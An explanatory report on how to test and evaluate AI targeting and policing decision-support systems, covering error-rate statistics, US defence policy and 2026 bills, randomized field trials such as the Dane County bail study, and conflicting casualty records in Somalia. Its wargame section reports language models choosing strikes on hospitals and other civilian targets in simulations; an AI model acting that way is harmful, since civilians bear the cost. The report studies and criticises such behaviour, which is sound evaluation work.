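A system that passes 300 tests without a mistake could still be wrong 1% of the time. If a force used it to propose 1,000 targets a day, a 1% error rate would mean 10 mistaken targets a day. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a mistake, and the tests would have to resemble the war in which the force later used the system.

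The main US policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which deals with autonomy in weapon systems. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Without one, testers can't show that a system fails the requirement. In 2012, the Pentagon created a special review for certain autonomous weapons. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) reported that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed it.

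The directive may soon change. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, and President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering a rewrite. The Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for its operational test office by two thirds. But Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt.

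### Assurance arguments

No single test can show that a system is safe to use. Engineers in fields such as aviation therefore write assurance arguments, which divide a broad claim into narrower ones and give evidence for each. For a targeting system, the broad claim might be that it won't increase civilian deaths. Narrower claims might be that it detects people near the target, that it warns users when its data is old, and that users notice the warnings.

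Stumborg and colleagues at the research organisation CNA provide material for such an argument. They collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 groups. Commanders could use the questions as a checklist before an operation, and buyers could turn each one into a contract requirement. For example, "Can the system recognise people whom the law protects?" could become "The system shall detect at least 95% of people within 100 metres of the target, by day and by night."

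The second version is much more useful than a general promise to behave ethically because a supplier can fail it. But somebody must justify the 95%. A system could also meet every requirement about individual strikes and still increase deaths by making more strikes possible. The original questions concern autonomous systems, so a buyer of decision-support software would have to add questions about what users do with its output.

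Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that regulators should examine each capability of a system, such as navigation or facial recognition, instead of asking whether the whole system counts as an autonomous weapon. This approach would include decision-support systems from the start. Such a system may not count as an autonomous weapon because people remain in charge, yet its use may greatly increase civilian deaths.

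One proposal is a public international database that lists each capability, its uses, its programming techniques and its known risks. Developers would also keep a longer and probably secret database for each system, covering its components and the risks at every stage from design to deployment. For a targeting system that recognises faces, testers would have to ask whether it can detect that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether it takes account of the surroundings, and whether it still works on people in disguise.

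Testers would also have to examine how the capabilities interact. Suppose one program identifies a man, a second estimates how many civilians are near him, a third proposes a munition and a fourth tracks him, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four will be right in only about 81% of cases. Testing each program separately would not reveal this, and could also miss cases in which one program's mistake causes an error in the next.

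A complete database would show only that somebody had considered these questions, because Conn and colleagues do not define what makes an answer good enough.

### Language models in simulated wars

Armed forces now also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to workflows in Maven during the war with Iran. Those workflows supported the use of over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

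*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark, or standard test, for the targeting choices of such models. In each simulation, one model plays six fictional countries through 14 turns of a conflict fought mainly from the air. Each turn, every country chooses up to three actions from a list of 30, and another prompt then produces a summary of the results for the next turn. Fifteen of the actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on purely civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The other 15 include messages, cyber operations and peaceful steps.

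Drinkall tested each of three models in 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of simulations with any such strike | about 2/3 | about 1/3 | about 1/6 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

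The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. LLaMA was also significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once. The models did not differ significantly in their strikes on dual-use targets. The region made little difference to most results.

The benchmark also measures how much civilian harm a model tolerates. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. These numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike was 28.4 expected deaths for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

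These results look less alarming when compared with random choice. Six countries, each with three actions on each of 14 turns, can take 252 actions per simulation, and a sixth of the actions on the list are strikes on civilian targets. Random choice would therefore produce about 42 such strikes per simulation, compared with LLaMA's 3.47. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but a military officer would have to justify proposing even one strike on a hospital.

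The strikes also came in clusters. LLaMA's 104 civilian strikes fell in about 20 of its simulations, GPT-4o's 45 in about 10, and Gemini's 27 in about 5. For each model, the simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five. The models may therefore differ mainly in how often a conflict reaches a first civilian strike, and much less in what they do afterwards, though five simulations are too few to be sure about Gemini.

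The average number of civilian deaths per strike can fall while total deaths rise, as in a real campaign. A model that bombs a hospital and then nine bridges lowers its average from 210 to 25.5. The calculation also leaves out strikes on military targets, so bombing a weapons factory in a city center adds no civilian deaths to the score.

### Do the scores predict real harm?

Drinkall says that the scores can be used to compare models, but not to predict how many people would die if commanders followed the models' advice. Half the list was strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The study also has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether staff officers playing the same game would have struck fewer hospitals. All three models are now old, and the study did not test Claude or Grok.

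A bigger problem is that the list labels every target correctly. The benchmark measures whether a model will choose a target listed as a civilian hospital. In Minab, the database listed a school as a Revolutionary Guards facility. A model that never chose a labelled school could still have recommended that one, just as the program with the verified veto would recommend striking a yard that its camera wrongly reported as empty. The models in the simulation also set strategy for a whole country, whereas a targeting DSS may mostly sort images and reports.

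To find out whether the scores predict harm, researchers would need to compare them with records of real harm for many models in similar use. Three models would not be enough, because there are only six ways to rank them, and scores unrelated to harm would have a one in six chance of producing the right order.

A bad score is much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a perfect score is that a model is safe. A model that proposes striking a labelled refugee camp, in a game with 25 alternatives that don't target civilians, has a fault that its developers should fix before anybody uses it for targeting.

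### The US bills of 2026

In May and June 2026, US senators introduced several bills on military AI, and most of them rely heavily on testing. Just Security compares what they would require:

| Sponsors | Main provisions on testing |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life |
| Gillibrand | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life |
| Schiff | Tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence, and of how people and machines work together, however the Pentagon buys the system |
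| Slotkin | Evidence that the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators, as a condition for waiving a ban |
| Kelly | Design and testing features that help people understand and oversee the system |
| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the performance and skills of military personnel |

Schiff's version comes closest to testing for harm, because a system that does well on an empty range may do badly in a crowded street. Slotkin's has the clearest standard for passing, but that standard applies only when the defence secretary wants to waive the bill's ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. A critic told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined creates a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. Klare replied that the exceptions are strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would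 find a way around Congress.

Comparing a system's error rate with people's is sensible but hard to do. If people are wrong 5% of the time and a system 4%, testers would need about 6,700 cases from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single error rate also treats all mistakes alike. Among 100 vehicles, an analyst might miss four tanks and mistake one bus for a tank, while a system misses one tank and mistakes four buses for tanks. Both have an error rate of 5%, but the system's mistakes endanger many more civilians. A system with a lower error rate than analysts can also make more mistakes in total if it proposes more targets.

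None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before deployment. As Just Security points out, they also give little guidance on what a successful test should show, and focus largely on autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force. Much of the software that helps find and propose targets could therefore fall outside their strictest rules.

Congress has since added some of these ideas to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate committee's version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require reviews before a system is developed and again before it enters service, tests in realistic operational environments, and a central record of failures, which Liang says would include near misses. It keeps Slotkin's ban but drops the waiver, which had required the comparison with human error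 rates.

The House version is less detailed, but one provision would directly affect decision-support systems by having the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The updated policy would have to include requirements for testing, training and audits, though the Pentagon would decide what they were.

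None of this was law by early December 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Negotiators then made progress, and they might release a final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill would lapse unless both chambers passed that text before the new Congress convenes in January.

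## Field trials: comparing decisions with and without the system

Tests on a range can measure how often a program misidentifies a bus as a tank, but not whether fewer people die once officers and commanders use it. Researchers can try to find that out with a field trial, in which people make real decisions, some with the system and some without it, chosen at random.

### What nobody sees after a shot

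Suppose a man is standing outside a shop with a knife, and an officer shoots him. If she had stepped back behind her car and waited, he might have dropped the knife or stabbed the shopkeeper, and nobody can know which. Police records show the result of waiting only for encounters in which officers waited, a problem known as selective labels. Officers probably wait more often when the person looks less dangerous. If 5% of people attacked someone when officers waited, the share of those shot who would have attacked someone if officers had waited could be 5% or 60%.

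The problem doesn't affect facts that the decision leaves unchanged. After a strike, investigators can still establish whether the building was a school.

A randomized trial avoids part of the selective labels problem. When researchers randomly assign which encounters get the system, they can compare deaths between the groups without knowing what would have happened in any single encounter. The problem remains when they ask whether decisions improved, because a fall in shootings could mean that officers stopped shooting harmless people, or that they held back from shooting people who then stabbed someone.

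### Comparing people with and without the advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how a trial can separate these two kinds of error. A program makes a recommendation in every case, but chance determines whether the person deciding sees it. A human always makes the decision, so a court or a police force can run the trial even where the law forbids leaving the decision to a machine. The method rests on three assumptions:

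- The recommendation affects the outcome only through the human's decision (single-blinding). This fails if a judge tells a defendant his score and he behaves differently because of it.
- Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, nothing about a case affects whether the human sees the recommendation (unconfoundedness).
- Every kind of case has some chance of ending up in either group (overlap).

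Randomisation guarantees the last two. The method also assumes that showing the recommendation in one case doesn't change the decision in another.

Here are invented results from a trial of software that advises officers whether to hold back, with 1,000 encounters in each group:

| Result | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officers hold back and the person attacks someone | 40 | 45 |
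| Officers hold back and the person harms nobody | 760 | 805 |
| Officers use force | 200 | 150 |

The first row counts missed threats, which rose by 5. Nobody can count the unneeded uses of force, because they are hidden in the last row. But let N be the number of people in each group who would have harmed nobody if officers had held back. Since chance formed the groups, N is the same in both, apart from random variation. Officers without advice held back from 760 of these people, so they used force on the other N − 760. Officers with advice used force on N − 805. The difference is

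(N − 805) − (N − 760) = −45

N cancels out, so the advice prevented 45 unneeded uses of force wherever N falls between 805 and 955. Without advice, between 45 and 195 of the 200 uses of force were unneeded. The police chief therefore knows that the advice reduced unneeded force, but not whether most of the force used without it was justified. This step has a reversed sign in the published article but is correct in the preprint of the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

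Whether the advice helped depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with an unneeded use of force. The advice reduced the total number of errors by 40 per 1,000 encounters, but it made things worse overall if a missed threat is more than nine times as bad.

The program doesn't decide alone in any group, but researchers can estimate a range for how many errors it would have made. Suppose that the program disagreed with 160 of the decisions that officers made without advice. In 100 of these cases, officers held back while the program recommended force. Of the people involved, 90 harmed nobody and 10 attacked someone, so the program would have made 90 errors that the officers avoided and avoided 10 that they made, a net increase of 80. In the other 60 cases, officers used force and the program would have held back, so nobody knows which decision was right. The program would have made 60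 fewer errors than the officers in these cases if it was right every time, and 60 more if it was wrong every time. Overall, it would have made between 20 and 140 more errors than the officers.

That range is wide, but it excludes zero, so it is enough to reject replacing the officers with this program. The range shrinks when the program and the officers agree more often, and results from the group with advice can narrow it further.

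### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, based on criminal history, the current charge and age. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the trial used these numbers to randomize the cases.

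The 2025 analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The share of people who had to pay cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%, so the score changed which people had to pay much more than it changed how many.

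The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the PSA, and the estimates were fairly precise. Following the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime. Its total error rate for non-white arrestees was also significantly higher than the judge's. Average conditional risk is meant to count such losses within a group. Decisions by Llama 3, now an old language model, were also harsher than the judge's. The data favour the judge over the PSA alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

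*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the whole trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with a two-year follow-up. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, release without payment fell from 58% to 45% when the PSA was available. But 28% of everyone in the PSA group was involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the other group, and chance could easily explain the difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

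Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the scores distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, and bail seemed to deter few of them. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released without payment but not if given, for example, a low cash bail. If the same share applied to people with the second-highest score, changing the decisions for 13% of them would change the outcome for about 0.65%, too few for most trials to detect.

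Ben-Michael and colleagues measure accuracy by counting a demand for bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime when released without it, whether or not bail prevented the crime. They acknowledge that whether a decision is right may depend on what would happen under both options, and that accounting for both would require stronger assumptions. The omission is serious for decisions about force, because a strike on a man who would have attacked someone counts as correct even if it kills his neighbours or a shouted warning would have stopped him.

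### Why force is harder to study than bail

Even the bail trial may not have fully met the single-blinding assumption, because prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the PSA too. A lawyer who saw a high score might have warned a client to be careful. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties where judges made the first decision from paper files instead of at a live hearing. This makes defendants less likely to learn about the score.

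In police encounters, the system's advice is more likely to affect how the other person behaves. An officer who hears "high risk" may approach with a hand on her gun, and a frightened man may then reach for his knife. The number of people who would harm nobody then differs between the two groups, so N doesn't cancel out. A simple count of deaths avoids this problem, because any death the advice provokes is still counted in the group that got the advice.

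In war, even comparing deaths between the two groups can fail to reveal a system's effect, because using it in one group can change what happens in the other. Suppose an army uses a phone-tracking program for a randomly chosen half of its targets in a city. Fighters notice that phones attract strikes and start leaving theirs with relatives. More relatives die in both groups, because analysts without the program also use phone records. The trial shows no difference between the groups even though the program has caused deaths in both. Similarly, a strike that kills a commander changes what his unit does the next day, including in cases assigned to the other group.

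The overlap assumption fails if officers insist on using the program for every urgent target. The trial then gives no evidence about urgent targets, where hurried mistakes may be most common.

Targeting software also increases the number of targets proposed. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 buildings and researchers show commanders its advice on half of them. The researchers can't learn from this comparison that only 100 buildings would have been proposed without the program. To measure that effect, they would have to assign the program to some brigades or districts and not to others, and count every death in each. This design also helps account for reactions that stay within a district. But a trial has far fewer brigades than targets, so researchers would have to record many more deaths to reach a firm conclusion.

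### Users who learn and adapt

A trial can also go wrong because its users change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Analysts check proposed targets for civilian buildings, and researchers look at their hundredth decision:

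| Analyst's history with the program | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time | 90% |
| Has had it all along | 84% |
| Had it for 99 decisions and has just lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain from first getting the program, here 10 points. The habituation effect is what long use adds or takes away, here −6 points. They add up to the global effect, 4 points, which is what an armed force would gain by adopting the program permanently. The skilling effect compares analysts who have just lost the program with those who never had it. Here it is −6 points, which would matter if the enemy jammed the network.

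To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning each user a schedule of access to the program. Some users always have it and some never do. Others get it partway through, or start with it and lose it, at times that vary from user to user.

Many trials instead randomise each decision separately, as the one in Dane County did. Users then spend only part of their time with the advice and develop weaker habits than they would in full use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the error in a long trial's estimate of the global effect approaches

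−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions with advice, μ is how often the algorithm is right, and β is how much long exposure raises the chance that a user agrees with it. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. If the algorithm is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because the enemy has changed tactics, the sign flips and the trial makes the algorithm look 4 points better than it would be in full use. The model assumes that the algorithm is equally reliable on every case, including those that people find hard.

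Raji and Liu, in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), explored related biases by reassigning Dane County cases to simulated judges. An earlier test of the real data found no such carry-over, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers who ran it said it might have been too weak to detect any.

Assigning whole histories requires many users. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, this method estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only if there were more than about 175 users when exposure had a strong effect (β = 0.2), or more than about 3,700 when the effect was weak (β = 0.05). A large police department has enough officers for the first case, but a targeting cell of 20 people doesn't. The method also requires the algorithm to stay the same throughout the trial, so developers couldn't retrain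 it during that time.

### How many deaths a trial needs

The bail trial could measure its outcomes because about a quarter of the people in it were involved in new criminal activity. Killings are much rarer. If two equally large groups of officers differ only in the system, and deaths occur independently of one another, the number of deaths that researchers should expect in the comparison group is about

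7.85 × (2 − r) / r²

where r is the proportional fall in deaths they want to be able to detect. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

For a 25% fall, the figure is about 220 deaths. To convert this into a number of officers, researchers need the rate at which police kill people. If the United States has about 800,000 officers, Campaign Zero's count of 1,314 deaths in 2025 comes to roughly 1.6 per 1,000 officers a year.

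| Fall in deaths to detect | Expected deaths in comparison group | Officer-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | about 29,000 |
| 25% | 220 | about 140,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | about 930,000 |

New York's police killed 16 people in 2025. If half the force got a new system, the half without it would kill about 8 people a year, and a trial designed to detect a 25% fall would take more than 27 years. The same trial would take about four months if every officer in the country took part. A vendor might report that killings in one department fell from 4 to 3, which is also a 25% fall but could easily be due to chance.

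These figures are optimistic. Officers in the same department share commanders, training and streets, so researchers would usually assign whole departments or districts. Suppose 10 deaths are expected in each one during the trial, and the true rates vary between them with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The variance in the comparison group is then 1 + 10 × 0.3² = 1.9 times as large as it would be if the rates were equal, and the trial needs data on nearly twice as many deaths. Comparing each district with its own earlier record would offset some of this increase.

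Deaths in war come in groups. If every fatal strike kills ten civilians, the comparison group needs 220 fatal strikes, or 2,200 deaths. It needs even more if most strikes kill one or two people and a few kill a hundred.

### Measuring something more common

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate outcome, a more frequent event that should rise and fall with deaths. If injuries are 50 times as common as killings, a trial could detect a 25% fall in injuries with about 2,800 officer-years in each group.

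Counting uses of force as a surrogate for deaths can mislead, because deaths also depend on how often force kills. Suppose a dispatch program cuts uses of force from 1,000 to 800, mostly by preventing scuffles over minor offences, but officers arrive at serious calls more frightened, and the share of uses of force that end in death rises from 1% to 1.5%. Deaths then rise from 10 to 12 even though officers use force less often. The surrogate could also make a system that prevents deaths look harmful. Tasers increased the use of force in London, but a city with armed officers might accept more handcuffing in exchange for fewer shootings.

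In the bail trial, for example, an evaluator who had used the judge's decisions as a surrogate would have reported that the PSA worked, because the decisions moved towards its recommendations. But the follow-up found no fall in crime.

A surrogate outcome is more reliable when few other factors determine whether it leads to a death. Shots fired at a person are a better surrogate than all uses of force, since whether a bullet kills someone depends largely on aim and medical care. But a system that sends ambulances sooner could save lives without preventing any shots. To check how well a surrogate works, researchers would need several trials that measured both the surrogate and deaths, each as large as the trials the surrogate was supposed to replace. A sensible compromise is to name shots and serious injuries as the main outcomes, report every death, and claim that the system saves lives only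 if the data on deaths support it.

### The trial in Louisville

*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a course that teaches officers to resolve encounters with less force. The trial, run with police in Louisville, Kentucky, is one that other departments could copy. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start at different times, in random order, until all have started. According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, the groups were the city's police divisions, and the data ran from January 2018 to April 2020.

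Divisions still waiting for the course serve as the comparison. If use of force fell by 20% in a division after its training, but also fell by 5% in untrained divisions over the same months, the researchers would attribute only the extra fall to the course. A simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute to the course the effects of other causes, such as a quiet winter.

In Louisville, uses of force fell by 28.1%, injuries to members of the public by 26.3% and injuries to officers by 36%, according to NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies. These falls were larger than the changes in arrests over the period, so fewer arrests alone don't explain them. The trial can't show whether fewer people died, because at the national rate a department with 1,200 officers would expect only four or five killings in that time.

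The design also limited what the trial could show. There were only nine divisions, and officers who moved between them took their training with them. Once every division had finished the course, no comparison group remained to show whether the effect lasted. The National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement* describes a later study in Indianapolis as the first replication. *Evaluation of the Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports that 1,563 officers there took a condensed eight-hour version, again in steps. Their attitudes improved immediately, but many of the gains faded.

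The course is a benchmark for AI tools with the same purpose. A dispatch program that cuts force by 10% is better than nothing, but a department that can afford only one should probably buy the course. A vendor who claims that its program beats the course would need a larger trial to show it. If the course cuts force by 28% and the program by 35%, force is only about 10% lower with the program than with the course, and detecting that difference takes about 1,600 uses of force in the course group. A trial with four groups (neither, course, program, and both) could also show whether the program further reduces force among officers who have taken the course.

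### Randomising in policing and in war

Some trials of predictive tools related to policing don't involve the use of force. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes one in Johnson County, where a model ranks about 27,000 people who have been booked into the county jail in the past three years and aren't there now. Each month, a mobile crisis team gets a list of 100 people to contact. The researchers randomly assign each person once, to the outreach group or a control group, so that nobody switches groups from month to month. The outreach group includes people from the top fifth and the middle fifth of the ranking, and the team doesn't know which fifth each person comes from.

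Hiding risk ranks from staff is a good way to find out whom outreach helps, because staff can't try harder with people ranked as high risk. But a trial of software that sends armed officers to a call should not hide the risk score from the officers, because the way they treat a person with a high score may be the main way the system causes harm.

Police may resist trials. A Louisville sergeant feared at first that researchers would treat officers like "test dummies", according to the National Institute of Justice's *What Works in De-Escalation Training*. He later worked with Engel, one of the researchers, on changes to the de-escalation course.

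Members of the public have a stronger objection, since nobody asks a driver at a traffic stop to consent to an experiment. A trial is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the system helps, because then no group gets treatment that the researchers believe is worse. An independent board should also watch the results and be able to stop the trial. If one group had 30 deaths and an equally large one had 10, the board should act, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 400 trials. Even in a successful trial, some people in the comparison group die whom the system would have saved. If the system cuts deaths by 25%, about 55 of the 220 people who die in that group would have lived if the police there had been using it.

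The usual alternative to a trial is to give everyone the system without finding out what it does. Dane County nearly did this even though it ran a trial. The memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get a PSA from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final results, which found no benefit, came out four years later.

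In war, the law limits what an armed force can randomise. It may be able to choose at random which staff see a program's advice, though it could never defend choosing at random which buildings to bomb. But attackers must take every feasible precaution, so a commander with good reason to think a warning tool protects civilians can hardly withhold it from half of the attacks for an experiment. This duty is less of an obstacle when the evidence for and against the tool is balanced, or when there isn't enough equipment for everyone.

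Staggered introduction suits an army that can't equip all its brigades at once. If trainers can equip only one brigade a month, the army can draw lots for the order without lengthening the average wait. The analysis can adjust for changes that affect all brigades, such as a ceasefire, but it can't easily separate the system's effect from that of a brigade's move from open country into a city in the month it gets the system.

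Silent running, in which the program stores a recommendation in every case but nobody sees it, is even safer. If investigators later find that 20 of the 1,000 targets that staff approved were civilian buildings, they can count how many of the 20 the program would have rejected, and how many real military targets it would also have rejected. They can also calculate limits on how well the program would perform alone, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with the PSA. However, they can't learn how staff would react to the advice.

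Withholding the program's warning from staff is indefensible if the program identifies a target as a school before the missile is launched. An armed force could solve this by having staff record their decision before they see the warning, then showing it to them before anyone fires. Investigators would learn what staff would have approved without help, and staff could still call off the strike. But staff who know that a check will follow may take less care, so their recorded decisions could be worse than those they would make without the program.

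## Casualty records and what they show about deployed systems

When nobody has run a trial of a deployed system, evidence about it has to come from records of strikes, shootings and deaths. In war, an armed force knows which strikes it carried out but often has nobody on the ground afterwards to count casualties. Outside monitors can collect accounts from residents, but they don't know what the pilot saw and sometimes don't know whose aircraft it was. The two groups' casualty totals can differ so much that whether a system looks safe depends on whose records are used.

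### How armed forces and monitors count

US strikes in Somalia are a good example because both the military and outside monitors have counted the dead. Most of the strikes target al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that controls large parts of the country. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, checks allegations of civilian deaths against the information it holds. It accepts responsibility only if an allegation is more likely to be true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

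Airwars, a UK-based organisation that records civilian harm, starts from public reports. According to The Intercept (2020), its Somalia database draws on AFRICOM's statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and military documents that journalists obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The database covers American ground operations as well as air strikes. Each entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* includes the date, the place, the suspected attacker and the strength of the claim, for example "single source claim". When sources disagree about the number of deaths, Airwars records a minimum and a maximum.

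AFRICOM had confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia by mid-2026, according to figures Al Jazeera took from the Guardian, while Airwars had listed 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. An earlier edition of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gave a range of 91 to 167 deaths, so even its minimum was about 15 times the official figure.

Part of the gap between military and independent casualty counts comes from their different standards of proof. Suppose that each of ten strikes has a 40% chance of having killed one civilian, so the expected number of deaths is four. A command that counts only deaths it considers more likely than not would report none, while a monitor that lists every allegation would give a maximum of ten.

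The two sides also disagree about who is a civilian. The Intercept (2019) described a case where AFRICOM classified a dead person as a terrorist, although it apparently did not consider that person even "associated with al Shabaab". Such classifications can conceal a targeting program's mistakes.

An official inquiry may also look at whether forces followed procedure rather than whether the system made a mistake. Pulitzer Center (2023) reconstructed a strike of 1 April 2018 that killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a ride with some men. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a woman and child had died but found that the forces had followed procedure. Anyone evaluating a targeting system would have to count both deaths, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

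### One operation, several death tolls

An operation at Jamaame, a town al-Shabaab had long controlled, shows how counts of a single event can differ. AFRICOM confirmed air strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November 2025, and Somali troops fought on the ground. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, AFRICOM assessed reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths and found too little evidence to link them to its strikes. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed relatives, hospital staff or other witnesses.

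Drop Site News (2025) spoke to four witnesses and counted at least 11 civilians killed by the air strikes and ground troops combined. According to Al Jazeera, The Guardian (2026) investigated explosions on the morning of 15 November and attributed 12 deaths, including those of eight children, to American strikes. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths, but for 16 to 18 November, so these may not be the same 12 people. In its *Somali Military Forces* entry, Airwars lists at least 21 people reported killed and notes that sources disagreed about who was responsible.

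Responsibility for a strike is harder to establish when other countries' aircraft operate in the same area. Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of a strike on 10 November 2026 that killed two men in northern Somalia. A relative said they were collecting frankincense. AFRICOM denied carrying out the strike. The United Arab Emirates, which shares an airbase in the region with the United States, did not answer questions, and local officials said the two countries share targeting information. If American software had helped to find the men, their deaths could be missing from all American records of the software's performance.

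Monitors who use broad criteria can mistakenly attribute another country's strike to the United States. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that such criteria also help to hold the United States accountable, since it has presented its covert strikes as the work of other countries.

The number of strikes can be uncertain too. For 2016, the US government counted 53 strikes outside areas of active hostilities and one non-combatant death. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* compares this with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 49 strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan that killed four to six civilians. The official rate is about 0.02 deaths per strike, and the Bureau's is 0.08 to 0.12. An evaluator comparing two periods could report a fourfold rise, even if the actual rate had not changed, by using the government's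 figures for the first period and a monitor's for the second.

### Police killings missing from official statistics

Official American counts of police killings have a similar gap, even though coroners can examine the bodies and reporters can visit the scene. One government count relies on death certificates and usually misses a police killing if the certificate doesn't mention the police. The Global Burden of Disease project's *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA* (2021) compared that count with databases built from news reports and public records, and estimated that it missed about 17,100 of the 30,800 people whom police killed between 1980 and 2018.

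Missing the same share of deaths every year would barely distort a before-and-after comparison, but improvements in recording can hide a real fall. Suppose police in one state kill 100 people a year and death certificates attribute 45 of those deaths to police. A new dispatch system then cuts killings to 80, but coroners also start mentioning the police more often, so certificates identify 60% of the killings and the official count rises from 45 to 48.

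Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing deaths by comparing two lists. If list A has 60 names, list B has 50 and 30 names appear on both, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

List A includes 30 of the 50 names on list B, or 60%, so A's 60 names are probably about 60% of everyone who died. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a person more likely to appear on the other. Two lists that both rely on newspapers will overlap too much, so the estimate will be too low. In Somalia, researchers would also have to match victims whom some sources don't name, and the method would not show whose bomb killed them.

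### Project Maven in Somalia

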